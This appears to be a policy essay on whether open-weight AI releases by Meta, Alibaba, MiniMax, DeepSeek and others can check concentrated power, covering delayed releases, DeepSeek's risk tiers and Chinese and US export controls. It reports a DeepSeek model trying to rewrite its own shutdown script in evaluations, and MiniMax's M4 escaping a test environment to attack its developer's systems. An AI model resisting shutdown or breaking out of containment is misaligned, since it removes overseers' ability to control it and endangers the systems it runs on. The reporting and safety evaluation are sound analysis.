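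The safety explanation is plausible, since Meta can't undo a release. But if Lambert is right, Meta made Muse Spark 1.2 acceptable for release with more training and a small loss of ability, so safety concerns can delay a release without preventing it. Wang also gave performance as a reason, and a company that closes a model because it performs well may just want to sell it. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters, because both lead Meta to keep its newest models closed and publish older ones.

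### Did competition bring Meta back?

Meta closed its main model in April and was publishing weights again in August, which some people might find reassuring. If competition brings releasers back within months, the check can survive a few such reversals.

The timing gives this view some support. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and Meta announced its return two weeks later. The Chinese releases had "turbocharged" the debate about openness in Silicon Valley, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. Meta also had reasons to want attention. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that its shares had fallen about 10% since the start of the year, and Nolan suggests that it was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars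 Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) likewise treats the announcement as a fresh start for a struggling strategy. Open releasers competed again in October, when the American start-up Reflection and France's Mistral announced the scores of their new open models, and Meta published the weights of a stronger one before either had published theirs.

However, Meta's plan to return to open models predates the Chinese releases of July. Zuckerberg had promised open Muse models in April, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Axios reported the plan that month. In the essay Meta published in August, he explains the timing differently, saying that the new research team was now up and running. Chinese competition may have made Meta hurry or publish a larger model than it had intended, but it can't explain the whole decision.

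Meta's return also looks slower when counted from Llama 4, which came out eighteen months before Muse Spark Open. Open models kept improving during Meta's absence because Chinese companies kept publishing them, but the absence left American releasers no longer near the top. By Lambert's count, without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one.

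Competition also may not push companies to release their best models. A company that wants developers to choose its open model only has to match the best free alternative, which may be well behind the frontier. Muse Spark Open was good enough to compete with Chinese models released months earlier. That competition did not require Meta to give away Muse Wonder, which Lambert places close to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

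The pressure on each company to release weights also depends on whether others do. If the Chinese companies stopped, Meta would have less reason to publish, so an order from Beijing could also reduce the number of strong American open models. Or Meta might publish more, to win over the developers that Moonshot and Alibaba had left behind. No past case settles this, because some other organisation has been releasing strong models for almost the whole time since Llama appeared.

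On the whole, Meta's record fits the commercial explanation better. The company was most open before it had model access to sell, and it became more selective afterward. Competition gives it a reason to keep releasing models, but so far not to release its best ones.

### Alibaba's mixed practice

Alibaba has changed course more often than Meta. In April 2026 it kept the weights of Qwen3.6-Max private (AI Beat, *Open Weights at One Trillion*). On 3 August it launched Qwen3.8-Max and said it would release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It did release them, for the first time for a model in its top "Max" line. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max and again kept the weights private.

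Customers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's cloud and apps. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), says Alibaba plans to open the smaller Qwen4 models but did not mention publishing the weights of the largest.

Alibaba's own test results don't really support the idea that it closed Qwen4-Max because it had moved ahead of the other Chinese developers. The model came first on only four of the sixteen benchmarks that Alibaba published. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Moonshot had put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro online twelve days before the launch. Alibaba therefore closed its model despite strong open competition from another Chinese developer, which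 counts against the expectation that competition will keep releasers open.

Alibaba's cloud business is a better explanation, though this is an inference about its motives. The average cost of a task on the company's internal test fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba published the weights, competing clouds could offer customers the same saving. By keeping them, it can charge less than its competitors and remain the only seller. Alibaba also cut the price of input to the model by 25%, which suggests that a company can put pressure on its rivals' prices without releasing the weights.

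Alibaba could release only its small Qwen models for a long time without attracting much notice, because those alone could keep it near the top of the download rankings. Programmers who adapt the small models would hardly be affected, but a court or election authority that needed the strongest available model to defend its network would have lost a supplier.

Moonshot, by contrast, published the weights of Kimi K3, then its best model, eleven days after launch. But it is short of chips, which gives it an unusually strong reason to let others host its models. Interconnected reports that Moonshot is also moving towards a stock-market listing, and describes the new licence as an attempt to earn more while staying open. Future shareholders may ask why the company doesn't keep its next model to itself, so its success could lead it to stop releasing weights.

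### Can a promise bind a releaser?

Companies have a fairly good record of publishing specific models they have promised. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the date it announced. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, and Meta published Muse Spark 1.2, if rather late. A company that broke such a promise would disappoint developers and damage its reputation. But a newspaper counting on the weights would probably have no legal claim, since it has no contract with the company.

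These promises also covered models that already existed. The check on power depends on future models, and the commitments about those are much vaguer. In the August essay, Zuckerberg says only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta could do this without ever releasing the weights of a frontier model.

The one formal change the essay announces is that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is controlled by its founder, and he presents this change as a limit on his own power. The board can find that a release fails the criteria, but under the terms the essay describes, it cannot make Meta publish a model that Zuckerberg would rather sell.

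Licences don't help much either, because they only set the terms for using a model that a company has already released. They don't require the company to release another.

A company could commit itself more firmly to releasing weights. A government or a group of customers could pay for part of the training under a contract that obliges the company to publish the weights by a certain date. The company could also deposit the weights with a trustee, with instructions to publish them a year later. Either arrangement would protect users if the company changed its mind, but not if it ran out of money before finishing training or if its government forbade the release. None of the main releasers appears to have made such a commitment.

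Such a contract would also have to specify how good the model must be. If Meta promised only to publish a new open model every year, it could keep its word with small models like Muse Glimmer. These would be useful on a laptop but little help to an election authority under attack from a president with a frontier model.

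## Releases that are delayed, reduced or restricted

A company can keep releasing open models and still withhold much of what it has. On 3 December 2026 MiniMax launched M4, its strongest model, but did not publish the weights. It has promised to publish them after running safety tests and reducing some of the model's hacking abilities. An election authority that has to defend its network this month can't download M4, and the version released later may be worse at that job.

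A halt is therefore one end of a scale. The lag of a company's open models is roughly

lag = own lag + hold-back,

where the own lag is how far the company's best model trails the frontier, and the hold-back is the time since its best model was only as good as the best one it has published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's best model is four months behind the frontier and that it publishes every model two months late. Its open models are then six months behind and stay there. If the company instead waits three months longer each year, the lag grows by three months a year. In a complete halt it would grow by twelve, so the company has gone a quarter of the way to a halt without ever refusing to publish anything.

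### Five ways to hold a model back

The mildest of these changes is a delay, in which the company sells access to a model first and publishes its weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, though it waited only eleven days. A delay weakens the premise that open releases keep pace with the leading actor. Anyone can measure the delay by comparing the launch date with the date the weights became available to download, but this misses any time the company spent using the model internally before launch.

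A company may publish a smaller sibling, a weaker model from the same family, in place of its best one. Alibaba plans to do this with Qwen4. The practice also affects the pace of releases. Outsiders can detect the substitution by running the same tests on the downloaded model and the paid service. More people can run a small model, which is one advantage for open models as a check on power.

A company can also publish a full-size model with certain abilities removed. Such a model could match the best open models on office tasks and still be poor at finding flaws in a server. This weakens the premise that a model behind the frontier still helps, because the model is much further behind in the removed ability than its overall score suggests. Ordinary benchmarks may not show the difference, so somebody has to test that ability directly. If the company never let outsiders use the full version,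 testers have nothing to compare the results with.

A restrictive licence leaves the weights intact but limits who may use or host them, which weakens the premise that people can lawfully run the models they have. This is the easiest restriction to notice because the terms are public, but it doesn't appear in download counts or benchmark tables.

Finally, a company may never release the weights. If enough companies do this, new releases stop keeping pace and the newest capable weights are no longer widely available. This is hard to recognise at the time because companies seldom announce that they will never publish a model. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, noted on 4 December that MiniMax had published neither M4's weights nor its licence. For a user who wanted to download a model that day, the only difference between M4 and Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max was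 that MiniMax had promised to release M4's weights.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has set out in advance when it will withhold weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. The fullest account is by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek reaffirms its commitment to open weights, which it says reduce dependence on any single point of failure. It treats releasing weights and selling access as separate decisions, so a model approved for the online service may not be approved for download.

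The policy covers four risk areas, which 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes:

- cyberattacks, meaning the ability to carry them out on a large scale
- chemical and biological risks, meaning help with designing, obtaining or using such weapons
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions
- loss of control, in which an AI system departs from its goals and escapes human control

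DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest existing open-weight models and with the frontier models that companies offer only through their own services. It makes the comparison separately for each risk area, because a model with a mediocre average could still be among the most dangerous in one area.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
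|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, thought about releasing in stages, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

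DeepSeek takes its red lines, the risks it would not accept, from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assesses this margin by expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing the full analysis.

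DeepSeek also has to test every model it plans to release openly with its online service's filters turned off. Those filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found in November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off.

DeepSeek's risk management policy allows it to pause a release, switch to another version of the model or remove dangerous abilities if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The policy could therefore lead to a delay, a weaker model or no release.

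Because the levels depend on other companies' models, a model can move down a level without changing. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is better at hacking than any open one, and its committee refuses to approve it. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model six months later, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment. While others keep releasing, the policy mostly causes delays. If they all stop, every DeepSeek model better than the strongest open one would remain at L2 or above, and DeepSeek's committee would decide whether open models advance.

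The L3 rule also limits how close open models can come to the frontier. DeepSeek may pass the best open model with its committee's approval, but to match the best closed model in hacking it also needs a documented margin. It can only compare its models with ones it can use, so if the leading actor keeps its strongest system secret, DeepSeek could reach L3 while still far behind that system.

For now the policy may hold back very little. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability, so a similar model would probably be at L1 unless it were unusually strong in one risk area. It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网 found on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. It relied on copies that readers had saved and gave no reason for the removal.

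### MiniMax and the other Chinese companies

M4 shows how several restrictions can apply to one model. MiniMax reports that M4 beats every other open-weight model on 27 of 30 benchmarks and that Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three. M4 remains well behind the best closed models. It scored 44.0 on a long programming test, compared with 73.3 for the leading closed model. If its results in the risk areas are similar, it would be at L2 under DeepSeek's rules.

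MiniMax found serious hacking abilities in its own tests of M4, as Ma reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined flaws to escape from a closed test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, after which the company strengthened its defences.

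MiniMax responded by restricting some of these abilities in the public version. TrustList's directory entry *MiniMax M4* (2026) says that a separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security research institutions, and that MiniMax hopes to finish the safety tests within weeks. Ma adds that these institutions will be domestic.

This last condition matters a great deal for the check, because an election authority in Brazil or Germany would want a model that can find unknown flaws but would get the reduced version. Inside China, the full version would go to institutions that the state can regulate and perhaps direct. If the Chinese government were the leading actor, it could get the Cyber edition, while most of those trying to check it could not. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in a similar way, but MiniMax also plans to give everyone else weights they can keep and modify.

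How much the public version loses depends partly on how MiniMax reduced its abilities. If MiniMax only trained the model to refuse certain requests, users could probably undo this with a little post-training. If the model never learned a skill well, users would have to train it in that skill, which takes expertise, suitable data and computing power. DeepSeek's policy gives priority to safeguards that still work after release, so better safety methods could make open models permanently less useful for defence as well as attack.

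Other companies are moving in the same direction. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, and Ma lists Moonshot among the companies that have reportedly disclosed new restrictions against misuse. Of the five Chinese companies most able to lead in open models, only Z.ai is missing from these reports. If the others all weaken the same ability, the election authority won't gain much from being able to replace one with another. The number of releasers and most benchmark scores would stay the same.

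### Licences and paid weights

DeepSeek releases most of its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, host and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. Many other releasers set stricter conditions. Meta's Llama licences required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. The Llama 4 licence also gave no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there, although they could use products that others had built on the model.

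Meta's current licence for Muse Spark Open limits larger firms that host the model, much as Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to make a deal first. A newspaper with its own machines can ignore such a clause, but one without them depends on hosting firms, which may decide that the model isn't worth the fee or the legal risk. MiniMax has used stricter, non-commercial terms, which rule out paid hosting and probably also bar use by a newspaper that sells subscriptions, though perhaps not by a court or an election authority. But a court allowed to use the model would still need a machine to run it on, because the terms bar companies from selling ready-made access to it.

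Chinese companies may soon charge more widely for the right to host their models. Goldman Sachs said in July that they could ask cloud platforms for licence fees, an idea it calls "paid weights", as Dina reported in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (2026). The bank named as candidates Moonshot and Z.ai, which earn almost nothing when other firms host their models for free. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, had already found it uncertain whether Chinese developers' ways of making money from open models would last.

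Paid weights could help the check on power, because a fee might persuade a company to publish a model that it would otherwise keep private. In the earlier example, the benefits of publishing a $1 billion model had to exceed $400 million in lost sales. If hosting fees brought back half of that, the benefits would only have to exceed $200 million.

Hosts would then need the releaser's permission, which the releaser or its government could refuse. This would matter most to people who can't afford their own machines. Those who already have the weights and the hardware could break the licence in an emergency and face a lawsuit later. Whether a company can revoke a licence it has already granted is a separate legal question.

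### The case for withholding a model

The safety argument for withholding weights, like the argument for open models as a check on power, starts from a concern to protect institutions such as courts, newspapers and election authorities. These institutions run on ordinary software with ordinary flaws. If MiniMax published the full M4 tomorrow, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could use it to attack an election server the same day. The election authority would have the same model, but it would have to find and repair every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

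A good deal depends on how fast each side can act. Suppose attackers need a days to turn a newly published model against a system, defenders need d days to repair it, and defenders get the model w days before everyone else. The system is exposed for

d − a − w days,

or not at all if this is zero or less. With invented values of 60 days for repairs and 10 for the attack, a system is exposed for 50 days if everyone gets the model at once, and a 50-day head start removes the exposure. This supports a delayed release with early access for defenders. It also puts a limit on the delay, since any wait beyond 50 days adds to the lag without protecting that system further. Some repairs take far longer, however. Replacing a broken encryption scheme in every device that uses it can take years.

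A company cannot recall weights once it has published them, so it also has a reason to check for dangers before release. DeepSeek itself found in a peer-reviewed study that open models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

DeepSeek's L1 rule rests on the idea that a new model adds little danger if it is only slightly better than one that criminals already have. This is often true of a single release, but ten small improvements can add up to a large one, and a company that looks only at the latest step might approve all ten. 程 reports that DeepSeek therefore records the cumulative contribution to a risk as well as the marginal one.

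The case for withholding an ability is much stronger for some risks than for others. An election authority has no use for a model that can help design a biological weapon, so removing that ability would take almost nothing away from open models as a check on power and could prevent a catastrophe. The case is less clear for hacking, the ability that MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent are reducing, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. A short delay that gives defenders in many countries a head start seems easier to justify than a permanent reduction or an edition released only to one country's institutions.

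### Can outsiders tell why a company holds back?

As with Meta, a company can have both safety and commercial reasons to sell access to its best model and publish the weights later. DeepSeek's L3 rule applies to those of its models that match the best closed ones. DeepSeek could also charge the most for these models, so the rule could suit its commercial interests even if its safety concerns are sincere.

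Because DeepSeek has described its levels, outsiders can check some of its decisions. If a model were clearly at L1 in all four areas, safety concerns would not explain withholding it. Government institutes and research groups could estimate a model's level by testing the online service, but the service's filters could make the model look safer than it is. These testers might rate a model L1 when DeepSeek, testing without filters, had correctly rated it L2. At L3 they can check very little, because DeepSeek keeps the safety margin in its internal records.

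The abilities a company removes can also suggest its motive. Customers pay for M4 mainly to write software and carry out long tasks, and MiniMax has promised to publish a model that does both. A company that mainly wanted to protect its sales would more likely withhold those abilities than restrict some hacking skills, so the safety explanation fits M4 fairly well. But it doesn't explain why only domestic institutions should get the Cyber edition. If M4 has found flaws in open-source software used worldwide, many of the people best able to fix them are abroad. MiniMax may find Chinese institutions easier to vet, or it may be acting in the national interest or anticipating the government's wishes.

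Independent oversight would make a safety explanation more credible, but DeepSeek's oversight is only partly independent. Its evaluators must be independent of the teams that manage releases. The ethics committee that makes the decision has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including product and operations, and it invites outside experts only when necessary (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). DeepSeek also commissioned an evaluation from Concordia AI, which published it in November. DeepSeek was less open in 2025, when DIGITIMES relayed a report that it had quietly assessed its systems' risks without revealing the scope of the review. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, still doubts that companies will strictly enforce safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

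National loyalties affect how people judge these motives. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that the Chinese restrictions were "not an abandonment of open sourcing" and reflected responsibility. In the same article, he accused those who warn about Chinese open models of using safety as a tool. American critics could make the same accusation against MiniMax. Outsiders have little reason to believe either side without tests they can repeat.

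An election authority without a model is equally exposed whatever the company's reason for withholding it, but the reason affects how long the authority will have to wait. If MiniMax is worried about unrepaired flaws, it can publish more once people have repaired them. If a company is protecting its revenue, it may release the weights once it can earn hosting fees or has a newer product. If it is following its government's wishes, it may hold the model back even after the flaws are repaired and the revenue is gone.

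## How governments can order a halt to releases

A government can forbid a company to release a model, and the same order may bind all the company's domestic competitors. The company cannot reverse that order, whereas it could change its mind if it had held the model back for its own reasons. Most of the strongest open models come from companies subject to the Chinese or US government.

### The tools a state can use

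Export laws cover goods such as weapons parts, and also technology, including designs and software. Because people in other countries can download a model's weights from a public website, a company that publishes weights there also exports them. A government can therefore use these laws to block an open release without passing any law about open models.

A government can forbid the export of a model outright or require a licence. If a licence is required, an official can delay the release by not answering the application. The company can sell access to the model while it waits, but the model may be out of date by the time the licence arrives.

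Governments can also use security laws to threaten individual employees. If leaking a model is a national security offence, an engineer who defies an order by uploading the weights could go to prison.

Limits on investors work more slowly. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology. Such limits make it harder for a developer to escape an order to halt releases by selling itself to a foreign owner.

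Officials can also just tell a company not to publish a model. This may leave no public trace, and the company can give a commercial reason for keeping the model private. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Alibaba most likely kept its Qwen3.6 flagship closed for business reasons. That is plausible, but a quiet instruction from officials would have looked much the same from outside.

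### What Beijing discussed in July 2026

In early July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. The officials discussed closed and open models, including some not yet released. They also raised the security offence described above and new limits on who may fund AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the scope was undecided and any limits might apply only to future models.

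Ten days after the report, Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech. Webster points out that the second of the four views on AI Xi presented there called for "security and controllability". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that Xi also asked for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. Many people took his encouragement of open source as a promise that releases would continue, but the phrase he used goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed.

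Chinese legal scholars had already proposed a way to combine openness and control. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. For basic open-source technology, developers would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not open technology that bears directly on national security. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concluded that Beijing was moving towards such a system, though the discussion was still among scholars and state media. The government published something similar two months later.

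### The draft catalogue of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of export-controlled technologies. When it revised the catalogue in 2025, the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2025), explained that companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and only have to register the contract for all others. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes separate rules under China's Export Control Law for items with both civilian and military uses, so a technology missing from the catalogue may still face controls.

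The draft revision of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The restrictions that matter most for open models are based on size and capability. Chan (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that they could cover models with 2 trillion or more weights, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size limit.

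Other provisions depend on a model's training data. Chinese law calls the data most important to national security "core data" and the next class down "important data". The draft would bar companies from exporting models trained on core data and require a licence for models trained on important data, whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws.

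| Treatment | AI technologies | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of models trained on core data; agents for defence or critical infrastructure; malicious-code generation | Not export it |
| Restricted | Models with 2 trillion or more weights or certain world-leading capabilities; models trained on important data; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Export it with a licence |
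| Outside the controls | Technology already public; access through APIs, websites and apps; lightweight models on users' devices | Export it freely |

The hacking provisions are hard to interpret. Almost any strong programming model can write malicious code once someone removes its safeguards, so a strict reading would forbid most of the open models that could help defend an election authority. The ministry probably means specialised tools, since it says the vast majority of AI technologies will remain free to export. MiniMax's plan to weaken the public version of M4 and keep its Cyber edition for Chinese institutions would satisfy even a fairly strict reading, though MiniMax may have had other reasons for the plan.

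Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that installing a large model on machines abroad could require a licence, but serving foreign customers through an API or app would not. Chinese companies could therefore keep their foreign customers without publishing any weights. This matters for the check on power because the company or the Chinese government could cut off online access, but not access to a model already installed abroad.

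### The registration rule

The catalogue was a draft, but from the day the ministries published it, companies had to register exports of the listed technologies on the commerce ministry's online system. This duty lasts until the final version comes into force. It covers transfers of ownership or control to someone abroad, licences to use the technology there, and exports already begun but not completed.

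DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registration as state approval. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed the registration needed to open-source some models and license them abroad, including some it had recently released and some it expected to release, as reported in 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). It is unclear which models DeepSeek registered.

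A registration rule is only a reporting duty if the ministry has to accept every complete registration. If the ministry can refuse one, companies effectively need a licence to release a model. Even under a reporting duty, officials learn which models are coming and have time to call the company before it publishes.

Companies may still welcome the rule. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of a Chinese AI start-up said that smaller developers had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the legal limits were, and that they now had two examples to follow. A clear procedure can therefore lead to more releases while making it easier for the government to stop them.

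The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have since changed the draft or adopted a final catalogue. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation.

### Could a company publish a new model with 2.8 trillion weights?

If the catalogue takes effect as drafted, a new Moonshot model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size limit and count as restricted even if its abilities were ordinary. If Moonshot had trained it on core data, export would be prohibited and the company could not get a licence for it.

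Otherwise, Moonshot might try to claim the exemption for public technology. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the exemption covers AI technologies that "have already entered the public domain" through open source or academic papers. Kimi K3 qualifies because its weights have been online since July. The new model would not seem to qualify. Moonshot may have used methods from published papers, but the weights are new and become public only when Moonshot uploads them, which is the export that the rule controls.

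The exemption for technology in the public domain probably covers only models that are already public, so a first release above the limit would need a licence. Moonshot could argue that an open release is exempt because it puts the technology into the public domain. But the ministry has said that exports of open-source AI could qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licences, which would have little purpose if every open release were exempt. MiniMax also registered open releases of models that had not yet come out.

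Moonshot could probably get a licence. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. Governments normally grant an automatic licence to anyone who files the right papers, mainly to keep track of exports. But Yicai Global says only that such exports "could qualify", so the ministry may still be able to exclude the largest or most capable models. Even a routine licence would add to the lag.

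A company could avoid the size limit by building a smaller but still capable model, like GLM-5.2. The test of world-leading capability is harder to avoid, and it matters more to open models' role as a check on power because it applies to the models closest to the frontier. It is also vaguer, since a ministry could decide that the best open model has world-leading capabilities, or that no open model does while American closed models are ahead.

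### Why Beijing has allowed releases

Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but did not. Webster concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable and also saw benefits. Open models show that China is a serious competitor, bring Chinese technology into companies around the world and put pressure on American developers' high prices.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Chinese officials stop tolerating open models. People who want to organise a revolt in China still have to communicate on platforms that check their identities and monitor what they write. The best models also need hardware that can cost millions of dollars, and their makers have trained them to follow some of the party's political rules. If Webster is right, releases are more likely to continue, but the models are less likely to check the party's power inside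 China, since officials tolerate them partly because they don't expect citizens to be able to use them against the party.

He thinks hacking is a more likely reason for a ban. A Chinese model as capable as Mythos could help criminals attack Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to it would damage China's reputation. But China was already vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs, and attackers need skill and computing power as well as a model. Officials might therefore tolerate more capable models than outsiders expect. A demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon could also alarm them, though they could respond by requiring developers to leave dangerous information out of the training data.

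His last reason is that China is behind the United States in AI. If a new ability turns out to be dangerous, the Americans will probably discover this first, and Beijing will have some months to block the next Chinese release. This reason weakens as Chinese models catch up. Beijing would then have less warning, and Chinese models would be more dangerous in the wrong hands, just when they were becoming most useful as a check on a leading actor with a frontier model.

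Cheung and Wang add that open weights let Chinese ministries, banks and the army run models offline, on secret data, without a supplier who could cut them off. This explains why Beijing wants weights to be available in China, but it is a weaker reason to let foreigners have them, because the government could give the same users a domestic-only model. They also quote an engineer at Zhipu (also called Z.ai), who says that publishing the largest models changes little for Chinese security, because few people have enough computing power to do serious harm with them, and the United States, which does, already has better models. By the same reasoning, few people could use such a model to resist a powerful state.

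Others think a halt is near. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said Beijing might find models with Mythos-like risks too dangerous to release, especially openly (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, predicts that hackers will use very capable open models in ways that embarrass the Chinese Communist Party, which will then rein in releases. It suggests that open models could be that capable within months.

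The draft catalogue gives each side some support. Beijing acted within months of these predictions, but it offered open releases an easier route instead of banning them. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. This seems right, because a ban on all open releases would sacrifice benefits that Beijing still wants, whereas refusing a licence to one or two exceptional models would sacrifice few of them. Chinese companies could then keep publishing dozens of models a year without the election authority ever getting the ones it needed.

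### American export rules and published weights

American export rules do not cover most technology that is available to the public without limits on further distribution. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it, so a new release can fall outside the rules just as an old one can.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the responsible agency as saying that the benefits of letting companies publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The essay considers the rule largely symbolic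 because of such exemptions.

The exemption even gave some developers a reason to publish. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule could apply to a model that a foreign company had trained on American chips, but the company could avoid it by releasing the weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Since then, Washington has had no legal tool for controlling published weights, according to Cheung and Wang, who wrote in August 2026.

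The order that led Anthropic to suspend the closed models Fable and Mythos in June 2026 was, according to Lawfare, the first American use of export controls on an AI model. It barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restrictions. A company that publishes weights has even less control over who gets them. If the government told Meta to keep an open model from foreign nationals, Meta could comply only by not publishing the weights.

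The exemption for published technology would give Meta an argument against such an order. But the Commerce Department wrote that exemption into its own regulations and could narrow it without asking Congress. It already controls some published encryption software until the developer notifies the government. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would do a poor job of containing them and would hold back innovation. Those are good reasons not to impose controls, but they might not deter a president who wanted to stop Americans from getting a particular model.

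### Would an order survive a free-speech challenge?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom to publish, and courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. No court appears to have decided whether model weights have similar protection.

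The closest cases concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

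Weights have a weaker claim than source code to protection as speech. Programmers can read source code, but nobody wrote the trillions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and hardly anyone can interpret them. The government could argue that it wants to control what the model does, not any idea the numbers express. A similar argument succeeded in 2001, when an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code was speech but allowed the government to regulate its practical effects. Meta could answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them is part of scientific exchange.

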